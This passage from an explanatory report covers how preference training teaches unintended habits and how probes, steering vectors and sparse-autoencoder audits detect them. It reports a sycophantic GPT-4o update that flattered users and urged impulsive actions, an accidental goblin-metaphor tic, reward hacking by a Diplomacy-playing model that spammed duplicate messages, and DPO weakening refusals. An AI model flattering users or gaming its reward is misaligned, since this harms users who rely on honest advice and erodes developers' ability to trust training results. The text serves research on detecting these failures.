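# Unintended behaviours learned from preference data, and how feature-level audits detect them

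## Preference training and the tools for looking inside a model

Preference training is a late stage in building a language model, in which developers tune the model on comparisons between responses. Each entry in a preference dataset holds a prompt, two or more responses to it, and a label for the preferred one. By this stage, the model has already learned from a very large corpus to predict text, and preference training influences which of many possible ways of answering a question it uses.

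A preference label records which response won, but not why. If the winning responses in a dataset also tend to be longer, more flattering or more heavily bulleted, a model can learn those habits along with the quality the annotators meant to reward. Researchers call this off-target learning. Developers can find such habits by testing the finished model, but only if they think of the right test. In a feature-level audit, researchers instead inspect the data or the model's internal computation and list which properties of a response the training rewards or has changed.

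Suppose an annotator compares two responses to a prompt asking why bread goes stale. Response A explains that the starch in the crumb slowly recrystallizes, using a bold heading and four bullet points. Response B is a plain paragraph that gives drying out as the only cause. The annotator prefers A, which is both more accurate (bread goes stale even in a sealed bag) and more heavily formatted.

### From one comparison to a trained model

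*Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) describes the three phases of the standard method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), before proposing a shorter one. The first phase is supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which developers train the model to reproduce good example responses so that it answers questions instead of continuing the text. The SFT model then writes pairs of responses to a batch of prompts, and annotators mark the better response in each pair, which becomes one row of the preference dataset.

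Turning such verdicts into something a model can optimize takes a statistical assumption. The usual one is the Bradley-Terry model, a formula for paired comparisons from 1952 that also serves to rank sports teams. It supposes that every response has a hidden score r, and that the chance of an annotator preferring A to B is

P(A preferred to B) = exp(r(A)) / (exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B))) = σ(r(A) − r(B))

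where σ is the logistic function, σ(t) = 1 / (1 + exp(−t)), which maps any number into the range from 0 to 1. With scores of 2.0 and 0.5 the difference is 1.5, and A wins about 82% of the time. Equal scores give a coin toss. Only the difference counts, so adding ten points to both bread answers changes nothing, and the score of a bread answer means nothing next to the score of an answer about tax law.

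A reward model is a network that learns to supply these scores. Developers often take a copy of the SFT model and put a linear layer on top, so that it outputs a single number for a prompt and response where the original predicted the next word. Training then minimizes

loss = −log σ(r(A) − r(B))

averaged over all pairs, with A standing for the preferred response each time. A reward model that scores the two bread answers equally has a loss of 0.69 on this pair. Once it puts A ahead by 1.5, the loss is 0.20. Any internal computation that separates A from B will bring the loss down, and one that detects bullet points may do as well as one that detects correct chemistry.

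In the last phase the model under training, which the literature calls the policy, writes its own responses. The reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the policy so that its scores rise. With nothing to hold it back, the policy could drift into odd text that the reward model happens to overrate. Developers therefore subtract a penalty for drifting and maximize

average of r(x, y) − β · KL(π ‖ π₀)

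Here x is a prompt, y a response from the policy π, and π₀ the starting model, normally the SFT model. KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how much two distributions differ; here it is the average of log(π(y|x) / π₀(y|x)) over the policy's own responses. The constant β sets the strength of the penalty. At β = 0.1, a response that is ten times as likely under the policy as under the starting model incurs a penalty of 0.1 × log 10, or about 0.23 points of reward. As Rafailov and colleagues explain, the penalty keeps the policy close to the kind of text on which the reward model is accurate. It also prevents a collapse into a few high-scoring answers.

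Direct preference optimization (DPO), their shortcut, pursues the same objective without a separate reward model and without sampling new responses during training. An exact formula gives the policy that maximizes any given reward under the KL penalty. Rafailov and colleagues read that formula in reverse: any policy π is the best policy for some reward, namely β · log(π(y|x) / π₀(y|x)) plus a term that depends on the prompt alone. In the Bradley-Terry formula the extra term cancels, because both responses answer the same prompt. What remains is a loss in the policy's own probabilities:

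loss = −log σ(β · log[π(A) / π₀(A)] − β · log[π(B) / π₀(B)])

At the start π equals π₀, so both logarithms are zero and the loss on the bread pair is 0.69, the same as for a coin toss. If training doubles the probability of A and halves that of B, the loss at β = 0.1 falls only to 0.63, so training keeps widening the gap between them. Each step pushes the policy towards the preferred response and away from the other, with more weight on pairs that the policy still ranks the wrong way round. In the 2023 experiments, on models of up to 6 billion parameters, DPO matched or beat RLHF with the algorithm usually used at the time on sentiment control, summarization and single-turn dialogue, and it was much simpler to run.

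Neither loss has a term for accuracy or layout. The annotator contributes only the choice of winner, and layout influences that choice. *What's In My Human Feedback?* (Movva, Milli and colleagues, 2025) reports that on LMArena, a website where visitors vote between two chatbots' answers, headings, lists and bold type are associated with a win rate 19 percentage points higher, after controlling for length.

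### Reading a model's activations

To find out which property a model has learned, researchers look at its activations, the numbers it computes while processing text. *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering* (2023) describes where a transformer, the standard design for language models, computes them. The transformer turns each token (a word or part of a word) into a vector, a long list of numbers. Every layer adds something to that vector, and the model uses the final version to predict the next token. This running sum is called the residual stream, and anyone with access to the model's weights can record it at any layer.

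The simplest instrument is a linear probe. To build one for formatting, a researcher collects responses with bullet points and responses without, runs them all through the model, saves one activation vector h for each, and fits a logistic regression:

P(bullet points) = σ(w · h + b)

Fitting the probe changes only the weights w and the offset b and leaves the model unchanged. Afterwards, w · h + b should be high for response A and low for response B. Probes like this can recover a surprising amount of information. Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025) recount in *Position*, for example, that a single linear transformation of a word's vector gives its part of speech. A reward model, like the probe, is a linear readout on top of a network, but the whole network is trained along with the readout.

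A successful probe shows that the information is present. Whether the model's behaviour depends on it is a different matter, and steering vectors offer a way to test that. Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues (2023), in *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, compute them as a difference of means:

v = average over all pairs of [a(p, c⁺) − a(p, c⁻)]

Here p is a question, c⁺ an answer that shows the behaviour, c⁻ an answer that shows its opposite, and a the activation vector at a chosen layer. In their set-up, each answer is a single letter at the end of the same multiple-choice question, so nearly everything except the behaviour cancels in the subtraction. In the bread pair, by contrast, subtracting the activations for B from those for A would give a direction that mixes accuracy with formatting, and averaging over a thousand similar pairs would not separate the two. Isolating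 formatting would require the starch explanation twice, once with bullets and once as prose.

Steering then changes the activation h to h + αv, in the notation of *OPIUM* (2026), a paper on the side effects of steering, and leaves the weights unchanged. A positive α should strengthen the behaviour and a negative one weaken it. When a user proposed eating only dessert at every meal, Llama 2 7B called this a great idea with a sycophancy vector added, and advised against it with the vector subtracted. The effects are uneven, though. On 50 held-out multiple-choice questions, the 13-billion-parameter version's average probability for the refusing answer rose from 0.78 to 0.86 with the refusal vector added and fell to 0.56 with it subtracted. For sycophancy, the probability fell from 0.63 to 0.56 with the vector subtracted, but it also fell slightly, to 0.60, with the vector added. Panickssery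 and colleagues also found that text quality declined at larger multipliers.

Both instruments require somebody to think of bullet points first. Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) do not. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023), an early application of the method to language models, needed only unlabelled activations. An SAE is a small network with two parts. The encoder turns an activation vector x into a longer vector z, and the decoder rebuilds x from z as closely as it can:

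z = ReLU(TopK(W(x − b) + c))

x̂ = Vz + d

W and V are matrices of learned weights, and b, c and d are learned offsets. TopK keeps the K largest entries and sets the rest to zero, and ReLU then sets any remaining negative entries to zero. Training minimizes the squared error ‖x̂ − x‖². Another version replaces TopK with a penalty λ‖z‖₁ on the total size of the entries, which also drives most of them to zero.

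Each entry of z is a feature, and each feature has its own direction in activation space, given by a column of V. "Feature" can also mean a measurable property of a response, such as its number of bullet points. An SAE feature may or may not track such a property.

Single neurons are hard to interpret because they tend to respond to several unrelated things. Sparsity is meant to produce units a person can read. A whole corpus touches on very many concepts but any one passage on only a few, so a code with few active entries does well when each entry stands for one concept. One of the SAEs used in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (Paulo, Mallen and colleagues, 2024) has 131,000 features, of which fewer than 60 are active at a time. In the middle of response A, several thousand raw numbers might reduce to a short list of features that includes bulleted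 text and food chemistry. The method also works on text embeddings, which are vectors that summarize a whole response. Movva and colleagues train small SAEs on the difference between the embeddings of the two responses in a pair. These SAEs have 32 features, of which about four are active.

The features come without names, and there are too many for people to name by hand, so a language model names them. Paulo and colleagues run the SAE over 10 million tokens of text and, for each feature, gather 40 snippets of 32 tokens in which it is active. They show these to Llama 3.1 70B with the active words emphasized and ask for a short description. One feature was active on phrases about retreating, regression and circling back, and the model described it as words for directional movement, often a return or reversal. To check a description, they give it to a model with a mixture of activating and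 non-activating snippets, and the model must identify which are which. Generating the descriptions costs about $200 per million features. A label can be too narrow if the snippets show only the strongest activations, or too vague to use if they are spread evenly over the activation range. There are also deeper doubts about whether labels describe the features accurately.

A plain probe is usually the better tool for finding a property that one can name in advance. Peng and colleagues cite a comparison on 113 classification tasks in which classifiers built on SAE features did not outperform classifiers built directly on the activations. This is unsurprising, since the SAE's reconstruction loses some information. They argue for SAEs when nobody knows beforehand which concept to look for. Someone opening a preference dataset with hundreds of thousands of pairs is in that position.

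*Anatomy of Post-Training* (Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues, 2026) treats the activation of an SAE feature, the projection onto a steering vector and the output of a probe as numerical estimates of how strongly a response expresses a concept. Researchers can use such a score for bulleted text, for example, to compare preferred with rejected responses across a dataset, or a model's responses before and after DPO.

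### Open models and open preference data

A good part of this research relies on OLMo, a family of language models from the nonprofit Allen Institute for AI (Ai2). Walsh, Soldaini and colleagues (2025, *2 OLMo 2 Furious*) released OLMo 2's weights, full training data, code, training logs and thousands of intermediate checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved during training. For its successor, Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025, *Olmo 3*) published the Dolci datasets, which include the preferred and rejected responses used for DPO.

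The DPO data for the chat model, Olmo 3 Instruct, draw on 259,922 prompts, and no person compared the responses for much of the data. In one type of pair, a large model (Qwen3 32B) wrote the preferred response and a very small one (Qwen3 0.6B) wrote the rejected one, on the assumption that the large model answers better. In another, a GPT model judged several responses and the worst was used as the rejected one. Ettinger and colleagues report that larger models write longer answers, that GPT judges tend to favour longer answers, and that models often learn the length along with the quality. The preferred response was more than 500 tokens longer in about a fifth of the unfiltered pairs, so the team capped the difference at 100 tokens in the chat and multi-turn parts of the data.

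An outsider who has only a finished model, and who notices bulleted answers to simple questions, cannot tell whether the habit came from the pretraining text, the SFT examples, the preference pairs or a later round of reinforcement learning. Checkpoints narrow this down. *Represented but misread* (2026) follows OLMo 2 7B from the base model through SFT, DPO and a final reinforcement learning stage, and anyone could put the bread question to those four versions to see at which stage the bullets first appear. With open preference pairs, they could then find the comparisons responsible, change them and train again. Ai2 (2026) describes how Goodfire, an interpretability company, traced part of the weakening of a safeguard in Olmo to individual Dolci examples in this way.

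Researchers can also use the data to train other models, as Bhalla and colleagues did with Dolci and Meta's Llama-3.1-8B. Open releases do not let researchers examine the strongest systems, however. The largest Olmo 3 models have 32 billion parameters, and the five Olmicro models that Ai2 released on November 30, 2026, with checkpoints from throughout their training, have between 275 million and 2.7 billion. Only the companies with the data can check whether a habit traced in models of this size would arise in the same way in a leading commercial model.

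## How a single reward score teaches behaviours nobody intended

A habit that sways annotators only slightly can appear in most of a trained model's answers. RLHF and DPO share an objective whose exact solution turns small differences in reward into large differences in probability.

### The best policy for a given reward

Take one prompt, and suppose that training could produce any distribution π over the responses to it. Written as sums over responses y, the objective is

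Σ π(y) · r(y) − β · Σ π(y) · log(π(y) / π₀(y))

The reward r(y) equals β · log exp(r(y)/β), so both sums fit under one logarithm:

−β · Σ π(y) · log(π(y) / [π₀(y) · exp(r(y)/β)])

The expression in square brackets is almost a probability distribution, except that its values do not add up to 1. Call their total Z and divide by it, which gives a proper distribution π*. The objective then becomes

−β · KL(π ‖ π*) + β · log Z

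Nothing the policy does can change the second term. A KL divergence is never negative, and it reaches zero only when the two distributions are identical. The objective is therefore highest when π equals π*, and the best policy is

π*(y|x) = π₀(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

Bhalla and colleagues call this an exponential tilt of the starting model. Each response keeps its old probability, multiplied by a factor that grows exponentially with its reward. For two responses to the same prompt Z cancels, and what remains is a rule about odds:

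π*(A) / π*(B) = π₀(A) / π₀(B) × exp((r(A) − r(B)) / β)

Suppose two versions of the bread answer contain the same sentences, one as bullet points and one as a paragraph, and the bullets add 0.2 to the reward. At β = 0.1, the odds of the bulleted version rise by a factor of e², about 7.4. If the starting model produced that version 10% of the time, the best policy produces it 45% of the time. At β = 0.05, the factor is e⁴, about 55, and the share rises to 86%.

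Under the Bradley-Terry model, a reward difference of 0.2 means that annotators prefer the bulleted version in only 55% of comparisons, which someone reading a sample of the labels would probably not notice. Those odds are about 1.22 to 1. The optimal policy multiplies the model's original odds of using bullets by 1.22 raised to the power 1/β, which at β = 0.1 is the tenth power, or a factor of about 7. If the 19-point advantage of formatted answers on LMArena meant a win rate of 69% instead of 50%, the reward difference would be 0.8 and the factor at the same β would be nearly 3,000.

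Real training runs stop well short of this because they have a limited number of steps and a network cannot set the probability of each response separately. The formula still shows which way training pushes and how strongly one part of the reward pushes compared with another. It also shows that training multiplies existing probabilities, so a response with no chance of appearing under π₀ has none under π*. Bhalla and colleagues note that post-training can hardly teach a concept that is too rare at the SFT stage, at least without damaging the model in other ways. Most off-target habits are therefore probably things the SFT model already did occasionally.

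The scale of the rewards also matters. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, point out that multiplying every reward by a constant c has the same effect as dividing β by c. Two reward models can rank every pair of responses the same way but produce different policies because one spreads its scores more widely. Developers will miss this difference if they only check how often a reward model picks the preferred response.

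### Splitting the reward into concepts

Developers usually want several things from a response at once, such as helpfulness, honesty and safety. Bhalla and colleagues therefore treat the single score as a compressed product of classifiers, one for each concept. Let c₁(x, y), c₂(x, y) and so on be scores for how well a response meets each criterion, and let the reward be the sum of their logarithms. Substituting this into the tilt gives

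log π*(y|x) = log π₀(y|x) + (1/β) · Σ log cᵢ(x, y) + K(x)

where K(x) depends only on the prompt. The log-probability of a response is its old value plus one term for each concept. If annotators lean towards bullets, bullets have a term of their own next to the one for accuracy, and the same 1/β multiplies both. Nothing in the equation marks one of them as a mistake.

The split assumes that the rewarded behaviours are statistically independent. If a response has a 90% chance of counting as accurate and an 80% chance of counting as clear, its chance of counting as both is 72% only if the two judgments are independent. Such judgments are often correlated in preference data, as quality and length are in Dolci.

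When two concepts are correlated, rewarding one can make the other more common, even if the other adds nothing to the reward. Suppose that accuracy adds 0.2 to the reward, bullets add nothing, and β is 0.1. Suppose also that 80% of the starting model's bulleted answers are accurate, against 50% of its plain ones. The average tilt is then 0.8 × 7.4 + 0.2 × 1, or 6.1, for bulleted answers and 4.2 for plain ones, so the odds of bullets rise by about 46%. Someone who compared the model before and after training would see more bullets and might wrongly conclude that the reward model favours them. Deleting a bullet term from the reward would change nothing.

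### What the labels leave open

The reward model has to work out the terms from the labels. Take the simplest possible one, which gives a points for accuracy and b points for bullets:

r = a · accuracy + b · bullets

In the bread pair, response A is accurate and bulleted and response B is neither, so their scores differ by a + b. A leads by 1.5 points whether a is 1.5 and b is 0, a is 0 and b is 1.5, or both are 0.75, so all three versions of the model have the same loss. If every pair in the dataset were like this one, a million more would give a very precise estimate of the sum but no information about how to divide it between a and b.

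The division makes no difference on the training pairs, but it matters once a policy writes its own responses. With a = 0, a wrong answer in bullet points scores as highly as a correct one. Training would then make bullets more common without improving accuracy, and would even reduce accuracy if bulleted answers happened to be wrong more often than plain ones.

Real datasets are less uniform. Some pairs compare an accurate paragraph with a mistaken list, and those pairs help estimate a and b separately. A team that suspects the reward score favours bullets can deliberately collect more of these pairs. Collecting more data from the same source is slower, because only the same small proportion of the new pairs will be of this kind.

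Even perfect estimates of a and b would not settle which preferences the model should act on. Annotators may really prefer bulleted answers when accuracy is equal, in which case b is above zero and every new batch of labels from the same people will confirm it. The developers still have to decide whether they want a model that acts on that preference. Flattery raises the same problem in a more serious form, since people can sincerely prefer the answer that agrees with them. Lamparth and colleagues describe the general problem as one of identifiability, because many reward functions explain the same preference data, however large the sample, and a spurious feature can look just like a relevant one.

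Testing the reward model on held-out comparisons does little to reveal a misaligned reward, because those comparisons come from the same annotators as the training data and have the same correlations. *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* (2022) describes three tasks in which learned rewards were often misaligned despite good accuracy on validation and test data, sometimes as high as 99.5%. Some of the problems went away when the researchers limited the reward model's input to features that caused success. Noise in the preference labels made generalization worse. The rewards also went wrong when the model could not observe everything that success depended on.

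That last condition is probably common with chatbots. An annotator who does not know why bread goes stale cannot tell whether the starch explanation is right, and has to judge by visible features such as confidence, length and layout. The paper is from 2022 and its tasks were much simpler than conversation, but its argument about test sets does not depend on model size.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

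Unwanted behaviours of this kind also occur in open models. For example, Bhalla and colleagues found that DPO on Dolci weakened refusals. OpenAI has described two cases in its commercial models in some detail. The more serious one involved GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT, which had 500 million weekly users at the time.

On April 24 and 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that made the model sycophantic, meaning that it tried to please users at the expense of honest advice. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger, urged impulsive actions and reinforced negative emotions. The company links this behaviour to emotional over-reliance on the model and risks to mental health.

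OpenAI trains ChatGPT's models on a weighted mixture of reward signals. These measure whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, whether it follows the Model Spec (the company's published rules for model behaviour), and whether users like it. The April update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with changes involving memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it alone. In OpenAI's early assessment, the combination weakened the primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and the ratings probably amplified the shift because users sometimes favour agreeable answers. OpenAI had seen memory make sycophancy worse in some cases, but had no evidence of a broad effect.

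Changing the weights alone can reverse whether a concept raises or lowers the total reward. OpenAI did not publish its weights, so the following numbers are invented. Suppose the primary signal subtracts 0.3 points from a flattering answer and the thumbs signal adds 0.3. With weights of 0.6 and 0.4, flattery lowers the total by 0.06 points, and at β = 0.1 its odds fall by 45%. With the weights swapped, flattery raises the total by 0.06 points and its odds rise by 82%. Testing each signal separately would not reveal this reversal, because neither signal has changed.

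OpenAI reviewed the update in several ways before release, but none of the required checks measured sycophancy. Offline evaluations, which are fixed sets of test questions, generally looked good. So did an A/B test, which compared the reactions of a small number of users given the new model with those of other users. The safety evaluations that could block a launch dealt mostly with harm by malicious users. OpenAI was researching related subjects, such as emotional reliance, but had not made this work part of the release process. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, although they were mainly concerned with tone and style, and nobody had asked them to look for sycophancy. OpenAI weighed their impressions against the good test results and launched the update, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

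The A/B test deserves particular suspicion because its metrics included side-by-side preferences and thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, and the clicks were also the basis of the new reward signal. A model that has learned to win approval should therefore do well on the test. Like held-out comparisons for a reward model, the test could confirm that training had worked, but it was poorly suited to detecting that users were rewarding the wrong thing.

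OpenAI found the problem after release, from two days of early usage, internal signals and user feedback. Late on Sunday, April 27, it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions given to the model before each conversation, to reduce the harm. On Monday it began to restore the previous version, which took about 24 hours. It then added sycophancy tests to the release process and promised to let behavioural problems such as deception or unreliability block a launch even when the A/B results look good. It also planned an optional early-testing phase for some releases and promised to give more weight to hands-on testing. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed too much attention to short-term feedback and said that future training would weight long-term satisfaction heavily.

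All of this is OpenAI's own diagnosis. Neither account describes an experiment that retrained the model without the thumbs signal and kept everything else the same, so outsiders cannot tell how much of the sycophancy came from that signal rather than from the other changes.

### The goblin metaphors

The other case was mostly harmless, and there is better evidence about its cause. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes how several generations of its models began mentioning goblins, gremlins and other creatures in their metaphors.

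After the launch of GPT-5.1 in November 2025, users complained that the model was oddly overfamiliar, and OpenAI investigated its verbal tics. A safety researcher who had noticed a few mentions of goblins and gremlins asked colleagues to include the two words in the investigation. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% since the launch, and use of "gremlin" by 52%. This did not seem alarming at the time, because no evaluation score had dropped sharply, no training metric had risen sharply, and a single mention of a goblin in an answer can be charming.

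Mentions of the creatures became even more common with GPT-5.4, and this time OpenAI broke the numbers down by personality setting. ChatGPT let users choose a personality, including "Nerdy", whose system prompt asked for a playful, enthusiastic mentor who would not take weighty subjects too seriously. Nerdy accounted for 2.5% of all ChatGPT responses and 66.7% of all mentions of "goblin". Those figures imply that the average Nerdy response mentioned goblins about 78 times as often as the average response elsewhere. If the cause had been a general internet trend, the mentions would have been spread more evenly across personalities.

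The system prompt explained part of this. To find out whether training had also contributed, the researchers used Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to go through responses that the model had written during reinforcement learning. They compared how each reward signal had scored responses containing "goblin" or "gremlin" and responses to the same task that contained neither. The signal that OpenAI had designed to encourage the Nerdy personality stood out, giving higher scores to the responses containing those words in 76.2% of the datasets in the audit.

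Comparing responses to the same task rules out the possibility that some tasks lead to both goblins and high scores, but it does not isolate the effect of the word. A response that mentions a goblin is probably more playful in other ways too, and the signal was meant to reward playfulness. This is the a-and-b problem again, because the reward model could have learned to score creatures highly, or to score highly a playful tone that often came with them. The effect on the policy is similar either way, since mentioning a goblin is an easy and reliable way to sound playful.

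OpenAI withdrew the Nerdy personality in mid-March 2026. For later training, it removed the reward signal that favoured the creatures and filtered the training data for creature words. A search of the data had shown that raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons were also verbal tics, while most mentions of frogs were legitimate. But GPT-5.5 had started training before anyone found the cause. Employees who tried it in Codex immediately noticed that it kept mentioning goblins, and OpenAI added a stopgap instruction to Codex's prompt. The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious* quotes the instruction, which forbids the model to mention any of these creatures, or any other animal, unless it is unmistakably relevant to the user's query.

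### How habits spread to unrewarded contexts

GPT-5.5 never had a Nerdy personality, but it used the creature words more than GPT-5.4 did, even with GPT-5.4's Nerdy responses excluded. The tilt formula does not predict this, because it treats every prompt separately and OpenAI applied the Nerdy reward only when the Nerdy system prompt was present. On all other prompts, the reward had no term for playful style, so the best policy would have used creature words exactly as often as before.

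A model uses the same weights for every prompt, so an update that makes "goblin" likelier after one system prompt can make it likelier after others, unless something in training counteracts it. To see whether this had happened, OpenAI tracked how often the model used creature words over the course of training, with and without the Nerdy prompt. The rate was lower throughout without the prompt, but both rates increased by nearly the same proportion. OpenAI concludes that the habit transferred from the Nerdy training. The matching curves support this, though some other influence on both rates could in principle produce them too.

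The habit could also pass from one model to the next. Developers often reuse a model's responses as SFT examples, and OpenAI found many examples with "goblin" and "gremlin" in the SFT data for GPT-5.5. In the formula, the tilted policy of one generation becomes part of the starting policy π₀ of the next. If a habit worth 0.2 points went through two full rounds at β = 0.1, its odds would rise by a factor of 7.4 × 7.4, or about 55, the same as in one round at β = 0.05. Removing the reward after the first round would prevent the second increase but not undo the first, which is presumably why OpenAI also filtered the data.

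Researchers outside the large companies have seen a similar spread in a board game. In *Data-Centric Interpretability for LLM-based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Yan, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained the open model Qwen3-235B to play Diplomacy, in which seven players negotiate in writing while they compete for territory. The reward came from the game rather than from preference data. The model received 1 point for each supply centre (a scoring territory) it gained and a bonus for holding more centres than at the start. To encourage negotiation, the researchers also gave it 0.02 points for each message it sent during movement phases, whatever the message contained. Fifty messages therefore earned the same 1 point as gaining a supply centre.

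To see what the model was learning, the team ran its game transcripts through another model, Gemma 3, and applied a ready-made SAE with 262,000 features. They then looked for features whose activity rose or fell over the 25 training steps. One of the rising features tracked duplicate messages, which was expected because a copied message earned the same 0.02 points as an original one. While reading the transcripts by hand, the researchers noticed that the model had also begun to write duplicate entries in its private diary, where it kept notes between turns, even though diary entries earned nothing. A second SAE feature tracked these duplicates, and a plain text search for both kinds of repetition gave matching curves, with both becoming more frequent late in training.

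Yan and colleagues interpret this as reward hacking (scoring points in a way the designers did not intend) that spread to a similar but unrewarded action. Sending a message and writing a diary entry are both tool calls with text attached, so one habit of repetition could produce both kinds of duplicate. Alternatively, the model may have been growing more repetitive in general, since the training had no KL penalty to keep it close to its original way of writing. The finding comes from one successful run in one game, and the researchers say they left causal relationships largely untested. Training again without the message bonus would help decide between the two explanations, because if the diary duplicates still appeared, the bonus could not be their cause.

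When developers teach good behaviour on purpose, it often doesn't spread as the behaviours in these cases did. Lindsey (2026), writing for Anthropic's interpretability team in *Interpretability team priorities update*, says that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that efforts to shape the character of Claude, the company's model, often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts.

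The two observations are compatible, and part of the contrast probably comes from what people notice. People are more likely to investigate a tic that turns up in a coding tool than one that stays inside a single personality setting. Nobody knows how many accidental habits stayed in the settings where they were trained. With deliberate training the bias is reversed, because developers want honesty everywhere and look for the places where it fails.

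Some behaviours, such as using the word "goblin" or repeating a text, take the same form in any conversation, so a small change to the weights may be enough to produce them everywhere. But honesty requires different things when a model summarizes a contract than when it reports on its own failed code. A reward for honest answers in one setting may teach only the phrases that honest answers contain there. This would be another case of underspecification, even though the developers chose the reward carefully.

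Poor generalization is not inevitable, though. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) used AI agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 to search for training methods that reduce ten failures, including deception, sycophancy and compliance with jailbreaks (prompts designed to get round a model's safeguards). Each attempt trained the target model for about half an hour on a single processor. The best methods reduced the failures on the benchmarks the agents were optimizing, on a benchmark they had not used, in audits with longer conversations, and in models up to 4.7 times as large. They also outperformed methods from 28 experienced researchers, who each had up to eight hours. All ten failures already had names and public tests, which the agents could use to measure their progress. OpenAI had no such test for sycophancy in its release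 process in April 2025, and it began counting mentions of goblins only because one researcher happened to notice a few.

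## Finding what annotators rewarded in a preference dataset

Movva and colleagues built What's In My Human Feedback (WIMHF), a method for finding rewarded habits that nobody has noticed yet. It lists features in plain English and estimates how much each one raises or lowers a response's chance of being preferred. The method needs only the responses and the preference labels, so developers can run it before they train a model.

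### From response pairs to named features

An embedding model turns each of the two responses into a vector of 1,536 numbers. The researchers subtract one vector from the other, which largely cancels what the responses share, and a small SAE represents the difference with about four active features out of 32.

Movva and colleagues leave out the ReLU step, which sets negative values to zero, so a feature's sign shows which response has more of something. For bulleted text, a positive value means that A has more, a negative value means that B has more, and zero means that the two don't differ in this respect. With ReLU, the SAE tended to learn two features for one concept, one for each response. The dictionary is small because pairs of answers differ in relatively few ways, and a larger one mostly adds repetition. However, going from 32 to 128 features on one dataset raised the number of distinct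 ones from 24 to 72, so the default list leaves out some finer distinctions.

To name a feature, the researchers show GPT-5 five pairs on which its value is especially high and ask what distinguishes the responses. They do this five times with different samples, which gives five descriptions. To test each description, they have a smaller model, GPT-5 mini, read 300 other pairs on which the feature is active and mark whether the description fits response A better (+1), response B better (−1) or neither (0). The description's fidelity is the correlation between these marks and the feature's values. The researchers keep the description with the highest fidelity, but drop the feature from the analysis if that correlation is not statistically significant after correcting for multiple tests.

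On average, 19.6 of the 32 features passed, compared with 4.9 when the researchers replaced the SAE with principal components, a standard way of summarizing vectors. But the test is fairly easy to pass. With 300 pairs and 32 tests, a correlation of about 0.18 is enough, which corresponds to 3% of the variance in the feature. The average fidelity was 0.33. A label that passes is related to its feature but may describe it badly. Movva and colleagues treat the descriptions as a starting point for reading the data.

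The last step brings in the annotators' choices. For each feature, the researchers fit a logistic regression:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(a + b · z + c · ℓ)

Here z is the feature's value for the pair, ℓ is the difference in word count, and a, b and c are fitted constants. Annotators often favour longer answers, so without ℓ, b would include some of the effect of length for any feature correlated with it. The regression controls only for length, so if bulleted answers also tend to be more accurate, b for bullets still includes some of the effect of accuracy. As a partial check, the researchers put each dataset's ten strongest features into one regression. Across five datasets, 47 of the 50 features remained significant.

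Each effect is the difference in predicted win rate between responses with more of the feature and responses with less. The 19-point effect of formatting on LMArena means that the more formatted response wins about 59.5% of the time and the plainer one 40.5%. At β = 0.1, the best policy for that preference would multiply the odds of formatting by about 47.

### What a dataset can measure and what its annotators express

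The first two steps find how paired responses differ, without using the labels. Movva and colleagues call these differences measurable preferences. If both responses in every pair had bullets, annotators' choices could not show whether they liked bullets. Expressed preferences are the measurable differences that also predict which response annotators chose.

The preferences a dataset can measure depend on where its responses come from. Annotators for PRISM and Community Alignment received the same instruction, to start conversations about values. PRISM's responses come from 21 different models, and they differ in style, tone and whether the model engages with a topic such as abortion at all. For Community Alignment, a single model wrote four responses to each prompt, with instructions to make their values diverse. Those responses differ more in content, such as whether they recommend luxury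 or thrift. A team that wants to learn what people think about a particular trade-off can therefore check that its responses vary on that trade-off before paying annotators to compare them.

### How much of the choice the features explain

If the features capture what annotators respond to, they should predict the annotators' choices. The usual measure is AUC, which is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect prediction. A regression on the SAE features reached an average AUC of 0.672 across five datasets, compared with 0.766 for a reward model fine-tuned from Llama-3.2-3B. *Learning interpretable descriptions of human preferences*, an earlier version of the work, attributes much of the embeddings' predictive power to five to ten concepts per dataset.

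Results for individual datasets vary widely around the average. On LMArena, the features scored 0.700 against the reward model's 0.716, so the list covers nearly everything the reward model learned to predict. On HH-RLHF, an Anthropic dataset about helpfulness and harmlessness, they scored 0.587 against 0.789. Most of that gap arises before the SAE is applied, since a classifier on the full embeddings reached only 0.647. An audit of HH-RLHF by this method would account for less than a third of the reward model's improvement over guessing, and the rest could include behaviours that nobody has identified.

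The researchers also removed questions with objectively correct answers, such as mathematics and coding, because annotators may judge those answers mainly on correctness, which embeddings are unlikely to capture. This filter might well have removed the bread question too. The results therefore provide little evidence about how annotators weigh accuracy against style.

Some Community Alignment annotators explained their choices in writing, and WIMHF never used these explanations. One person, comparing plans for a bike tour, wrote that the list format made the route easier to follow, and the most active feature for that pair was about lists. A language model judged 5,000 explanations and matched 60.4% of them to at least one of the pair's four active features, compared with 33.3% for four randomly chosen inactive features. The gap is large, but the judging was lenient, since a third of the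 explanations matched a random inactive feature. It also ignored direction, so a complaint about lists would count as a match for a feature that favours them.

Three machine-learning researchers from outside the project rated the 47 features that had stayed significant. By their median ratings, all 47 were interpretable and 41 were helpful for understanding what people prefer. The researchers judged whether each description was clear and worth pursuing, not whether it accurately described the feature.

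Rerunning the method on HH-RLHF with a different random seed or embedding model gave broadly similar lists of features, though not every match is close. For example, one feature is about withholding instructions for harmful or rude acts, but its nearest match under the other embedding model is about brief and unspecific answers.

### What the seven datasets reward

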